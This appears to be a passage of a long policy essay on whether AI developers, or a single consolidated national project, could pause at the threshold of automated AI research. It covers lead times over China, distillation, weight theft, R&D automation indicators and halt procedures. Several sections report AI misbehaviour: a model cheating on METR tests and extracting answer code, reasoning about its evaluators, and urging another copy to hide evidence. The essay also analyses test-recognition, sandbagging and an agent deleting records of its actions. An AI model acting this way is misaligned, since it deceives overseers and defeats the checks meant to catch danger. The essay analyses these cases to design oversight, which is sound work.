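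These results all rest on a guess about how much safety research achieves, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, a limit on monthly risk delays development by a year. If safety research were half as productive, the delay would be 25 months, and if it were a quarter as productive, 52 months. If it achieved nothing, some slowdowns would be worse than going at full speed, because a developer would take the same dangerous steps and spend longer with a dangerous model at each step. Reserving most compute for customers and safety research would then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Allowing only older models to do AI research, a stricter version of Amodei's waiting period, would raise it by 16.8 points.

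This objection is harder to answer than the one about China because it applies even if every developer stops. The best evidence against it is progress like that reported by Anthropic, whose AI agents closed 97 per cent of a gap in supervising stronger models. That result suggests safety research can achieve something, but it does not show how much the research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

### The burst after a pause

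Companies could keep buying chips and finding better algorithms during a pause in training. Many researchers call this unused potential an overhang and fear that capability would jump when work resumed. The advance would then be faster and riskier than steady progress, and the world would have less experience with the weaker systems in between.

Gan's scenario shows how large the burst could be if compute quadruples each year, as in his model of a joint pause. If a developer pauses for the first 12 months and then returns to its usual division of compute, it completes the remaining 18 months of development in about 11 months, so the year-long pause delays the end point by only about five months.

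This pause lowers the risk by almost five percentage points even if nobody learns anything from it. The developer waits while its model is still relatively safe, then spends less time with the dangerous ones. If the pause begins after month 12.8 and nobody learns anything from it, it raises the risk, because the developer is then waiting with a dangerous model. But Gan assumes that an advance in capability is equally dangerous however quickly it happens, so his result doesn't address the worry that a burst of progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to notice problems.

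His model suggests one remedy, limiting how much compute goes to capability research after the pause. A developer that used half of its compute for this research before a year's pause could match its old speed with an eighth of its compute afterward, and use the rest for safety or customers. A single project could impose this limit on itself, but separate companies would need a law or an agreement that lasted beyond the pause. Better algorithms would be harder to offset, since a regulator can't measure them as easily as chips.

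### Who would control the switch

An authority that can refuse permission to train a model also has some power to decide who gets advanced AI. Adam Thierer argues more broadly against such power in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns AI companies, and "soft" versions, in which it takes shares or part of their profits. He argues that markets discover which ideas work by letting many companies try different ones, and that under state ownership, officials would choose the companies and technical approaches instead. He also thinks the history of government control over communications technology shows dangers to competition and free speech.

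Thierer's argument is stronger against a single project than against a pause. Officials would have fewer choices under a law that applied the same rule to every frontier developer than they would if the government owned the only developer. Thierer prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulations to state ownership. An advocate of a pause could accept almost everything he says and still want a capability limit that courts could review.

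A worldwide pause is more worrying, since inspectors would need to monitor chips and perhaps researchers in many countries. Bostrom warns that a strong apparatus of control could push the future in a totalitarian direction and that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. But never stopping doesn't guarantee that power stays dispersed. If one company pulled far ahead in a race, its unelected executives would decide who had the most capable AI.

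### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Some people would welcome the permanent ban that Bostrom fears. Sanders and Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026 (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and unveiled it on 23 September. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. The department would also supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

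The summary's definition may cause problems. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Most researchers would call that AGI, and some might argue that it covers models already on sale. A separate test covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, an ability closer to the danger but much harder to measure.

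The bill would avoid some of the objections to a pause. A permanent ban would need no plan for using the time, and no burst of development would follow it. But it would give up whatever benefits only superintelligence could provide, and other countries would still have to be persuaded not to build it or prevented from doing so. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake", citing medicine, science, productivity and living costs, though its president, Daniel Castro, offered no estimate of the loss.

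Supporters think the danger outweighs this. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project gave another reason not to rely on Amodei's alternative. They argued that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so a regulator that judged models one by one could end up approving dangerous development.

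If they are right about the tests, a limit that doesn't depend on judging each model is safer. That supports a long ban, but not necessarily a permanent one. In Bostrom's model, never launching is best only when the initial risk is extremely high and safety research makes almost no progress. He notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an indefinite worldwide ban, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

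## How much time consolidation would buy

A single project could pause only until a competitor outside it caught up. Its advocates expect it could pause longer than a separate company could, because it would have a larger lead over its remaining competitors. Estimating how much longer takes some arithmetic and some guesswork about China.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a leading developer is ahead of its nearest rival by G months of the leader's progress at full speed. The rival advances at f times the leader's full speed. The leader slows to v times its full speed, where v = 0 is a halt.

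After t months the rival has made f × t months of progress and the leader v × t, so a lead of G months has shrunk to G − (f − v) × t. It runs out after G/(f − v) months. If the leader's reduced speed still matches the rival's, the lead never runs out.

With f = 1, a nine-month lead allows a halt of 9/(1 − 0) = 9 months, or development at half speed for 9/(1 − 0.5) = 18 months. Both delay the leader by nine months, since at half speed it makes nine months' progress in 18. A halt puts all of that added time into one model, while half speed spreads it over several.

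Halting and running at half speed delay the leader by different amounts if the rival is slower or faster than the leader at full speed. Against a rival at f = 0.75, the leader can halt for 12 months or run at half speed for 36, which delays it by 18. Against a rival at f = 1.5, it can halt for six months or run at half speed for nine, which delays it by four and a half. The leader gains more time by slowing down if its rival is slow, and by halting if its rival is fast. In practice, the leader can use only part of its lead G. A developer willing to give up a third of a nine-month lead could halt for three months against a rival at f = 1.

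### How large the leads are

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. He therefore calls Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining very substantial. At f = 1, a complete six-week halt would use up half of a three-month lead but only a sixth of a nine-month one. Anthropic's delay probably used up less of its lead than a complete halt would have, because the company could continue other work on its models.

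Merging the American companies into one project would lengthen the possible pause by roughly three to nine months, because the project's nearest rival would be a Chinese developer six to 12 months behind instead of an American one about three months behind. That extra time is most of what a national merger could offer.

Measurements of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones mostly fit Amodei's range, though they differ in what they measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that led the index was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap between American and Chinese models is the most relevant comparison for a merger confined to the United States.

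Other measurements compare closed models, which only their developers can run in full, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this gap is a rough guide to how far behind China is. The gap also limits the lead over everyone else, since any company with enough chips can start from an open-weight model.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, compared with three months in its October 2025 estimate. But the average gap in points was eight, which is about seven months of progress, since the best models have gained about 14 points a year.

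The two numbers can differ because a lag in months is usually measured from the last closed model that a rival has matched, regardless of how much better the newest closed model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from a different index. In June 2026 the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model had already reached 60. A developer working out how long it can pause needs to know how far rivals are behind its newest model, so the seven-month figure is the better guide.

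The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks, one of which required 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models four months older on the short tasks, and as well as one almost seven months older on the long attacks. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months during most of 2025.

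AISI is less confident in its results on long attacks because it ran fewer of them. It also warns that open-weight models may not make the same jumps that closed models recently made. That caution seems justified, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October. The tests were different, so the gap has not necessarily widened again.

The remaining estimates are judgements. The AI Futures Project puts China three to six months behind. In 2026 Anthropic described Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" on model intelligence, and in April of that year Kyle Chan testified to a House committee that the lag was "several months or more".

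These figures have two weaknesses as values of G. They mostly compare released models, and a company may have a much better one in internal use. They also count calendar months, although the leader has been speeding up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of improvement on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in a year. If the pace rose steadily over that year, Anthropic made as much progress in the last nine months as it would make in about 7.3 months at its present pace. A rival that had sped up just as much could make that progress in 7.3 months.

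### Whether a merged project would be faster

A merger might also lengthen the lead by making the project faster than any of its members. In their essay for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson point out that speeding up American development could reduce racing, because a country with a larger lead can go slowly later.

A single project would move faster by pooling compute. The AI Futures Project says the United States has about five times as much compute as China but leads by only a few months, because both countries divide their chips among many AI companies and other uses. One project could devote far more chips to a single line of research.

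Gan's simulation of a joint pause assumed that quadrupling compute doubles research speed. By that rule, a merger of three equal companies would do research √3, or about 1.7, times as fast as each did alone. Against a rival at the old speed, its lead would grow by about 0.7 months every month, or nearly nine months in a year. But combining three organisations takes time, and if the project ran at half its members' old speed for the first six months, it would finish the year only about 1.4 months further ahead than without the merger. A merger close to the threshold could easily shorten the lead, which is a problem for promises to join forces at the last moment, like the one in OpenAI's Charter.

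The gain in compute could also be smaller than it looks. Companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and a merger frees those chips only if the project serves fewer people.

Hadshar and Davidson see two drawbacks to pooling. A centralised project would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer projects could reduce innovation. A commenter on the essay added that the project would probably be worse managed than the best of several competing companies. Because progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, code and data, the commenter argued, a badly run organisation with ten times the budget could still fall behind. In reply, one of the pair tentatively agreed that centralising was more likely to slow development than to speed it up, but had not worked out how much compute a single project would have.

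Even if a merged project were faster, the extra lead would come at a price. Suppose the threshold is 24 months of full-speed work away and a rival at f = 1 is nine months behind. The rival will reach the threshold in month 33. Three versions of the leading developer compare as follows:

| Leader | Reaches the threshold | Can halt there for |
|---|---|---|
| Unmerged, at full speed | Month 24 | 9 months |
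| Merged, 25 per cent faster | Month 19 | 14 months |
| Merged, 20 per cent slower | Month 30 | 3 months |

The rival reaches the threshold in month 33 in every case, so pooling compute adds no time overall. It leaves less time before the threshold and more after it. This is an improvement if, as Amodei and Bostrom think, researchers learn most from highly capable models. Scher and colleagues would probably see it as a loss, because they think a halt becomes harder to enforce as models improve.

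The table also helps to judge a reply to Hadshar and Davidson that counts bureaucratic slowness in favour of a merger, because if centralising slows progress, researchers have more time to solve alignment. The answer from the essay's side was that this is a reasonable position, but that slowing down by becoming less competent at everything is a poor substitute for competently prioritising work on risk. Bureaucracy would delay safety research too.

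The slow project in the table gives researchers six more months before the threshold and six fewer after it, and it can't choose when to use those months. The reply is much stronger if no rival is close, because the project's own pace then determines when anyone reaches the threshold. It is also stronger if the rival advances mainly by copying the leader, since a slower leader gives it less to copy.

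### What China might do

China's response could cancel much of the gain. Hadshar and Davidson think an American merger might prompt China to merge its own developers, perhaps more efficiently. Even an equally successful Chinese merger would shorten the American lead in months, leaving the American project less time to stop than it has now. If both countries became 1.7 times as fast, f would still be 1, but China would close a gap that now takes nine months in about five.

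China might not respond this way. Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, and that their national programmes try to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government services. An American merger could change that, since Chinese leaders would see that Washington considered AGI worth an enormous effort. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that China would speed up and that centralising would not significantly improve America's chances of reaching AGI first. They say they could be wrong if China lacks the chips.

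China is short of chips. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's paper about competition with China, cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, would reach 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60 per cent more than it would without American sanctions. If each country pooled its own compute and China had a fifth as much as the United States, Gan's rule would make Chinese research about 45 per cent as fast. With a nine-month lead, the United States could then halt for 20 months before China caught up.

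But China could also try to slow the United States. Hadshar and Davidson mention a blockade of Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of most new advanced chips. A merged project would keep the chips it already had, so it would not lose its lead at once, but it could not grow as planned. A long blockade could remove the advantage that pooling was supposed to provide. China would suffer too, because its companies also use chips made in Taiwan, bought legally or not.

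### How leaks speed up a rival

Chinese developers have kept within months of the frontier with far less compute, partly by copying the leaders. One method is distillation. The Decoder reported that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also blames chip smuggling and the use of American chips in foreign data centres. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that distillation and the extraction of trade secrets help Chinese laboratories make up for their lack of compute. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it has an interest in stressing the leaks, but copying raises f even if its figures are inexact.

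Suppose a rival's own research gives it a speed of 0.45 and copying adds 0.55, for a total of f = 1. A nine-month lead allows a nine-month halt. If the leader prevented half of the copying, f would fall to about 0.73 and the halt could last over 12 months. If it prevented all of the copying, the halt could last 20 months. The split between research and copying is invented, but it shows why a project that stopped leaks could gain more time than one that only pooled chips.

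Past lags give a rough estimate of f, which is about 1 if a rival stays the same number of months behind. The average open-weight lag on Epoch's general index changed little between late 2025 and spring 2026, which suggests a value near 1. AISI's hacking tests suggest a higher value. The midpoint of AISI's range for the lag fell from eight months to five and a half in about a year, so open-weight models made about 1.2 months of progress per month.

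Those values describe a rival chasing a leader that keeps moving. A halted leader produces nothing new to copy, although rivals can still distil its existing models while customers use them. In Gan's simulation the follower took 12 months to close a six-month gap after the leader stopped, which makes f one half on average. The halts, in months, then come out like this:

| Lead | f = 0.5 | f = 1 | f = 1.2 |
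|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 6 months | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| 9 months | 18 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 12 months | 24 | 12 | 10 |

The low value is more plausible for a long halt than for a short one, since a rival can keep benefiting from the leader's existing models for a while. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if China would have to push the frontier itself. Because that is a different task from catching up, a Chinese developer might match a halted American project quite soon but take much longer to get far ahead of it.

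Theft of model weights is worse than copying because it can close most of the gap overnight. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merged project to be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money for protection and probably the government's help. But it would be a more attractive target, and China might attack earlier, before the defences were ready. It would also have more staff and buildings to protect if it grew much larger than the companies it replaced.

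Suppose, for illustration, that three companies have nearly equal models and each runs a 5 per cent risk of theft every month. Over a nine-month halt, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 75 per cent. A single project with the same monthly risk would face a 37 per cent chance. But if the merger provoked attacks that tripled the monthly risk to 15 per cent, the chance would be about 77 per cent. Hadshar and Davidson do not know which effect is larger. They suspect that merging would do more to keep weights from weaker thieves than from China, which matters most for the length of a pause.

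The government could also stop leaks by imposing strong security on several companies without merging them, and export controls can slow China with or without a merger. A single project might find it easier to keep its best models off the market, which would reduce distillation, but the public would lose access to them.

### Who remains outside

A merger within one country removes only the domestic rivals that join it. Unless the government also restricted newcomers, another American company could start from an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier and continue development while the project halted. Adding allied countries would probably change little, since the nearest foreign rival is Chinese.

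A law that made every American developer stop would allow a pause of similar length to one under a merger, because both would leave the same Chinese rival. The extra time from consolidation is therefore whatever it gains through faster research or better security, minus the months lost to disruption from the merger. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and estimates disagree on whether consolidation would speed up research.

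If the rival moves at the leader's full speed (f = 1), a halt lasting the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September needs a lead of the same length. With a nine-month lead, the rival must move at no more than 0.75 of the leader's full speed for a one-year halt, and at less than 0.4 for a two-year halt. In an interview reported in February 2025 in Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, Amodei proposed using export controls to keep a two-year lead over China and using part of that lead for safety. In November 2026, he estimated the lead at one year at most.

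Only a project that included China would remove the nearest foreign rival as a limit on how long a pause could last. It could then pause for the couple of years that Scher and colleagues expect before another country caught up, but the treaty they propose would provide the same time without a merger.

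## Recognising the threshold and giving the order to stop

Even a long lead doesn't help if nobody notices the threshold in time. To stop there, a developer needs a signal that the threshold is close, someone with the authority to order a stop, and a rule for starting again. The argument for a single project relies on it handling all three at least as well as separate companies would.

### What the indicators show

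If the threshold is the start of automated AI research, the obvious signal is the share of that research AI already does. Anthropic points out that only evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up its own development. In September 2026 it published such evidence in its R&D Automation Index, which rates tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (AI works alone). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leading", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

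Whether Anthropic has passed the threshold depends on how much of a task AI has to do. Claude worked at level 3 or above on more than 90 per cent of the work and at level 5 on none of it, so Anthropic is well past the threshold if level 3 is enough and short of it if level 5 is required. The rating method is also open to doubt. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff did them, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

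A high share of AI-led tasks need not mean much faster progress, because the remaining tasks can hold up everything else. In an August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but, it believed, not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (reported in Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*).

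Both findings can be right. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double. METR also warned that its index covers easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Anthropic's staff give much higher estimates. In informal polls in October, some said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Such answers are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey behind it was small and its questions too coarse. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggested that an outside party should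 run these surveys. Anthropic's engineers now ship about eight times as much code as before, but The Decoder noted that the real gain in productivity was unclear.

Even measures of the finished models give conflicting results. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the blogger Benjamin Todd found that Anthropic's capability index and Epoch AI's differed on whether progress had sped up. His best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while gains in mathematics affect Epoch AI's more.

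### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A developer might care less about the present speed than about whether the loop will keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when that would happen. In their model, research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. They give each link an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the result when its cause rises by 1 per cent. If the three elasticities multiply to more than 1, the acceleration sustains itself:

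1. Algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The return to research is therefore about ln 3/ln 3, or 1.
2. The elasticity of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. The elasticity of research effort to capability, *r*, is the least certain. Since 1 × 6.5 × *r* must exceed 1, *r* must be above 0.154. Each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

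Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. With that estimate, the three elasticities multiply to about 0.6, so AI can be speeding up Anthropic's research without the loop sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger.

The 15 per cent figure depends on uncertain inputs. In another estimate they list, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, and the required gain would fall to about 7 per cent, which the loop would already have reached. If research effort grew tenfold while algorithms tripled, the required gain would be about 32 per cent. The growth in effort is hard to know because companies do not publish how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI agents.

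A single project would have these figures for every developer it absorbed. It could also run an experiment proposed by Cunningham and colleagues, giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute to see which matters more. This is an advantage over companies that keep their data from one another, though a regulator could also demand it from each of them.

### Why there is no obvious moment to stop

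Better data would not remove the need to choose a rule. Applied to Anthropic in 2026, five plausible rules give different answers:

| Stop when | Reading in 2026 | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| AI does large parts of most research tasks | More than 90 per cent of the work | Yes |
| AI leads most research tasks | 26 per cent of the work | No |
| AI does some research entirely alone | None of the work | No |
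| Models improve twice as fast as before | 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Unclear |
| The loop sustains itself | A gain of 9 per cent, where about 15 is needed | Probably not |

Whoever writes the rule therefore largely decides when the stop comes. A gradual rise also makes it easy to put the decision off, because a project that kept going at 26 per cent has little new reason to stop at 27. Waiting for full automation would give a clearer signal, but in its May review METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI research could speed up substantially before then. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that people may be unable either to detect an extreme intelligence explosion or to rule one out in advance.

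Hastings-Woodhouse tries to solve this with early reporting. In her design for a government project, technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They also report whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities, or effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grows by a set amount. The level that triggers a report is deliberately lower than the one that triggers a halt. The gap would have to be wide, because the share of work that Claude led rose by about four percentage points a month between February and August. At that rate, a quarterly figure could be 13 points out of date before the next one arrived.

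### Tests that a model can recognise

A project could instead set the threshold by testing what its models can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes skilled humans. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained details of the expected answer.

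The result depends on how METR scores the cheating. If METR counts it as failure, the estimated horizon is about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40. If METR discards those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours (13 to 11,400). If METR counts cheating as success, the estimate is over 270 hours. A rule to stop at 40 hours, a normal working week, would have halted development under the second and third methods but not the first. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

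METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. A single project could compare a confusing result with those of its own past models, but it would have no independent rival near the same level, so this check would be weaker.

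Concealment is a greater worry than cheating. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about how METR was evaluating it. OpenAI also reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from these reports, because a company that notices obvious misbehaviour would probably notice worse misbehaviour too. It would worry more if a later model behaved much better, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

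Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence that a model is sound if a faulty model can recognise the test. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of a serious hidden fault, and a sound model always passes. If a faulty model passes 20 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of a fault to about 2 per cent. If the faulty model recognises the test and passes 95 per cent of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 9.5 per cent. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, so a project that waited for a high score before stopping might stop too late. METR says the usual pre-release tests cannot rule out such concealment, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

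### Who could halt a training run

Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run on suspicion of extreme and imminent danger. The staff member would contact a designated senior colleague, and no one else would need to agree. Senior staff would take turns in this role and stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. She compares the arrangement to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production.

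The longer the halt lasted, the more senior the approval it would need. Within an hour, the staff member might have to justify it in writing to the teams that check compliance and monitor risk. If they found the danger credible, the matter would go to the project's Board and a senior government official within several more hours. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that someone could use a false alarm to sabotage the project. Staff could instead request a halt, and these teams would review the request quickly, but that might be too slow in an emergency.

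The President could also order an immediate halt, for example if a foreign government threatened war over the project. For security, the data centre would not be connected to any outside network, so there could be no remote switch. The order would have to go through the same designated colleague, which makes that person a potential point of failure.

The design's other safeguard does not need anyone to raise an alarm. The Board would have to approve each step by a supermajority, after the technical teams had presented a safety case:

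- before pretraining begins
- after pretraining, before reinforcement learning and other later training
- before staff use the model for research or any other internal purpose
- before the model gains access to more systems, data or compute

These checkpoints suit a gradual threshold because the project advances only if someone shows that the next step is safe. But if no full safety case is possible, as Hastings-Woodhouse fears for very advanced models, the Board would have to hold the project at a checkpoint, perhaps for years, or accept a weaker case. She also wants a hard limit on how much AI may speed up research, since work that moves 30 times as fast could need at least 30 times as many hours of human review.

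Almost all of this could work in separate companies. Congress could give a board the same power over several developers, much as Amodei wants a regulator to be able to block a training run. A single project would need only one order, and a false alarm would use up a smaller share of its longer lead. A one-week stop is about a thirteenth of a three-month lead but about a fortieth of a nine-month one. The project's staff might therefore be a little quicker to raise an alarm.

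### One warning sign, from researcher to halt

Suppose an agent that is writing training code for the next model tells another copy to delete a record of what it did. Under this design, the warning would have to get through several steps:

1. A monitoring system has to pick out the message. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Its system for reviewing past actions flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 to people. The message could easily be among the rest.
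2. A researcher has to read the message and take it seriously. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A busy researcher might treat the deletion as a bug and train the model not to do it, which could teach the model to hide it better.
3. The researcher has to ask for a halt, and the designated colleague has to carry it out. The researcher might fear for a career, or the colleague might be hard to reach. Halting the training run would also leave other agents free to continue their research.
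4. Within an hour, the researcher has to make the case in writing. One deleted record is thin evidence, and the senior staff might decide to resume.
5. The Board has to agree that the danger is real. Its members may disagree, and they will get most of their facts from the project's own staff.

The later steps could be quick. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies use for urgent warnings. In its first year, that system cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. She also proposes a formal dissent channel, in which a three-person panel outside an employee's chain of command would review their complaint and a representative would keep their identity secret.

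These measures do little for the first two steps, where the warning is most likely to be lost. A single project would have the same problem at those steps as a company. It might do worse if it ran more agents, or better if it used its lead time to read more of their work.

### Starting again

To resume after a pause, the project would need a safety case and a supermajority of the Board. One of Hastings-Woodhouse's models for the Board is a nuclear safety board with up to five members, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from the same party. If a supermajority meant four votes out of five, one party could not restart the project alone. But the rule would be weaker if seats were vacant or the President could dismiss members who voted no. Her design also lets lower levels resolve a concern without the Board, and it doesn't say how long a halt must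 last before only the Board can end it.

The evidence for a restart would often be poor. After a halt, the project would probably change the model's training and repeat the test the model had failed. If the model then passed, the fault might be gone, or the model might have learned to conceal it. The Board would therefore need to know what had caused the fault, not only that the model now passed the test.

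A company that pauses on its own also decides when to resume, as OpenAI did with Astra. A single project would be no worse in this respect, but it would be less constrained than a company under a regulator or a country in a treaty that requires notice before it leaves. If the government ran the project, the same government would control the developer and appoint its overseers.

### Stopping in public and continuing in private

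If a developer claims that an ability is years away and a rival then demonstrates it, outsiders learn that the claim was wrong. A single project would remove most of the rivals that Hadshar and Davidson count on to expose mistakes, and it could hire many of the remaining independent experts. Hastings-Woodhouse herself suggests METR and Redwood Research as sources of Board members.

The project could then announce a pause but continue developing AI. It might halt its largest training run, which uses a great deal of power, while leaving thousands of agents looking for better algorithms. It could also broaden what it counts as safety work. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that, in a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6 per cent of its AI research compute to safety, and that it counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work.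 A project that counted such work as safety could continue much of it during a pause without technically lying.

Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes that the United States tell China about a serious pause and, ideally, provide verifiable evidence of the AI ability that caused it. This evidence would show why the project had reason to stop but not that it had stopped, so she suggests that a separate team at a national laboratory develop ways of checking, including chips that block forbidden work. The team would sit outside the project's secret core so that other countries could take part. She cites an estimate that prototypes of such chips would take about 18 months of concentrated work, so the team would have to start long before the project reached the threshold.

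At home, the design relies mainly on government auditors. An inspector general with technical staff could demand records and take complaints from whistleblowers. Inspectors general in the Defense Department already report to Congress twice a year. The public sees those reports within 60 days, but without the parts whose disclosure could harm national security, which in a project like this might be the important ones.

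Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's report on the company, which shows how this can happen even without state secrecy. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the evidence would have given others "a roadmap" for going faster, in a post that ETV Bharat reprinted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had kept the right to tell readers that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on that evidence. A national project would have a stronger reason for secrecy, because it would be keeping the evidence from a foreign government. Its auditors would need at least the same right as METR, and Congress would have to protect that right. Embedded evaluators, which several companies have promised to admit, could also work in a single project, but only if the project could not dismiss them.

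Hadshar and Davidson's deepest worry is that such protections would not last. Competing companies have to sell their best systems and keep customers' trust to survive, but the leaders of a single project could choose to drop market access and outside oversight. The project could keep its most capable systems for itself, and a small group inside might build secret loyalties to itself into them. With fewer independent experts, this might go unnoticed until the group tried to seize power. For this reason, Hadshar and Davidson think consolidation is probably harmful on balance, though they are very unsure, and they accept that a well-designed project might concentrate power only slightly more than several companies would.

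Hastings-Woodhouse limits the Board to judging technical safety, partly to keep it from gaining too much power. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants emergency plans for an attempted coup inside the project, which might include a shutdown or military intervention. But whoever can halt the only frontier project also has a say in who may use its systems during the pause and on what terms work resumes. If there were several developers, a group that misused that power would still face others with comparable systems.

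## Whether a single project would choose to stop

The leaders of a single project could decide to carry on even if they had a long lead, a clear warning and a good procedure for halting. Consolidation lets somebody stop all the merged work with one order. Whether that person would give the order depends on why the project exists, who pays for it and what happens to an official or executive who halts it.

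A longer possible pause can make up for some unwillingness to use it. Suppose a leading company could pause for three months before a rival caught up, and would do so 60 per cent of the time, for an average pause of 1.8 months. A single project that could pause for nine months would match that average if it were willing to stop only 20 per cent of the time. If merging the companies lengthened the possible pause only to four months, the project would have to be willing 45 per cent of the time. If a law already bound every American developer, separate companies could pause for about as long as the project, so the project would have to be as willing to stop as the regulator to match their average pause.

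### A project that exists to win a race

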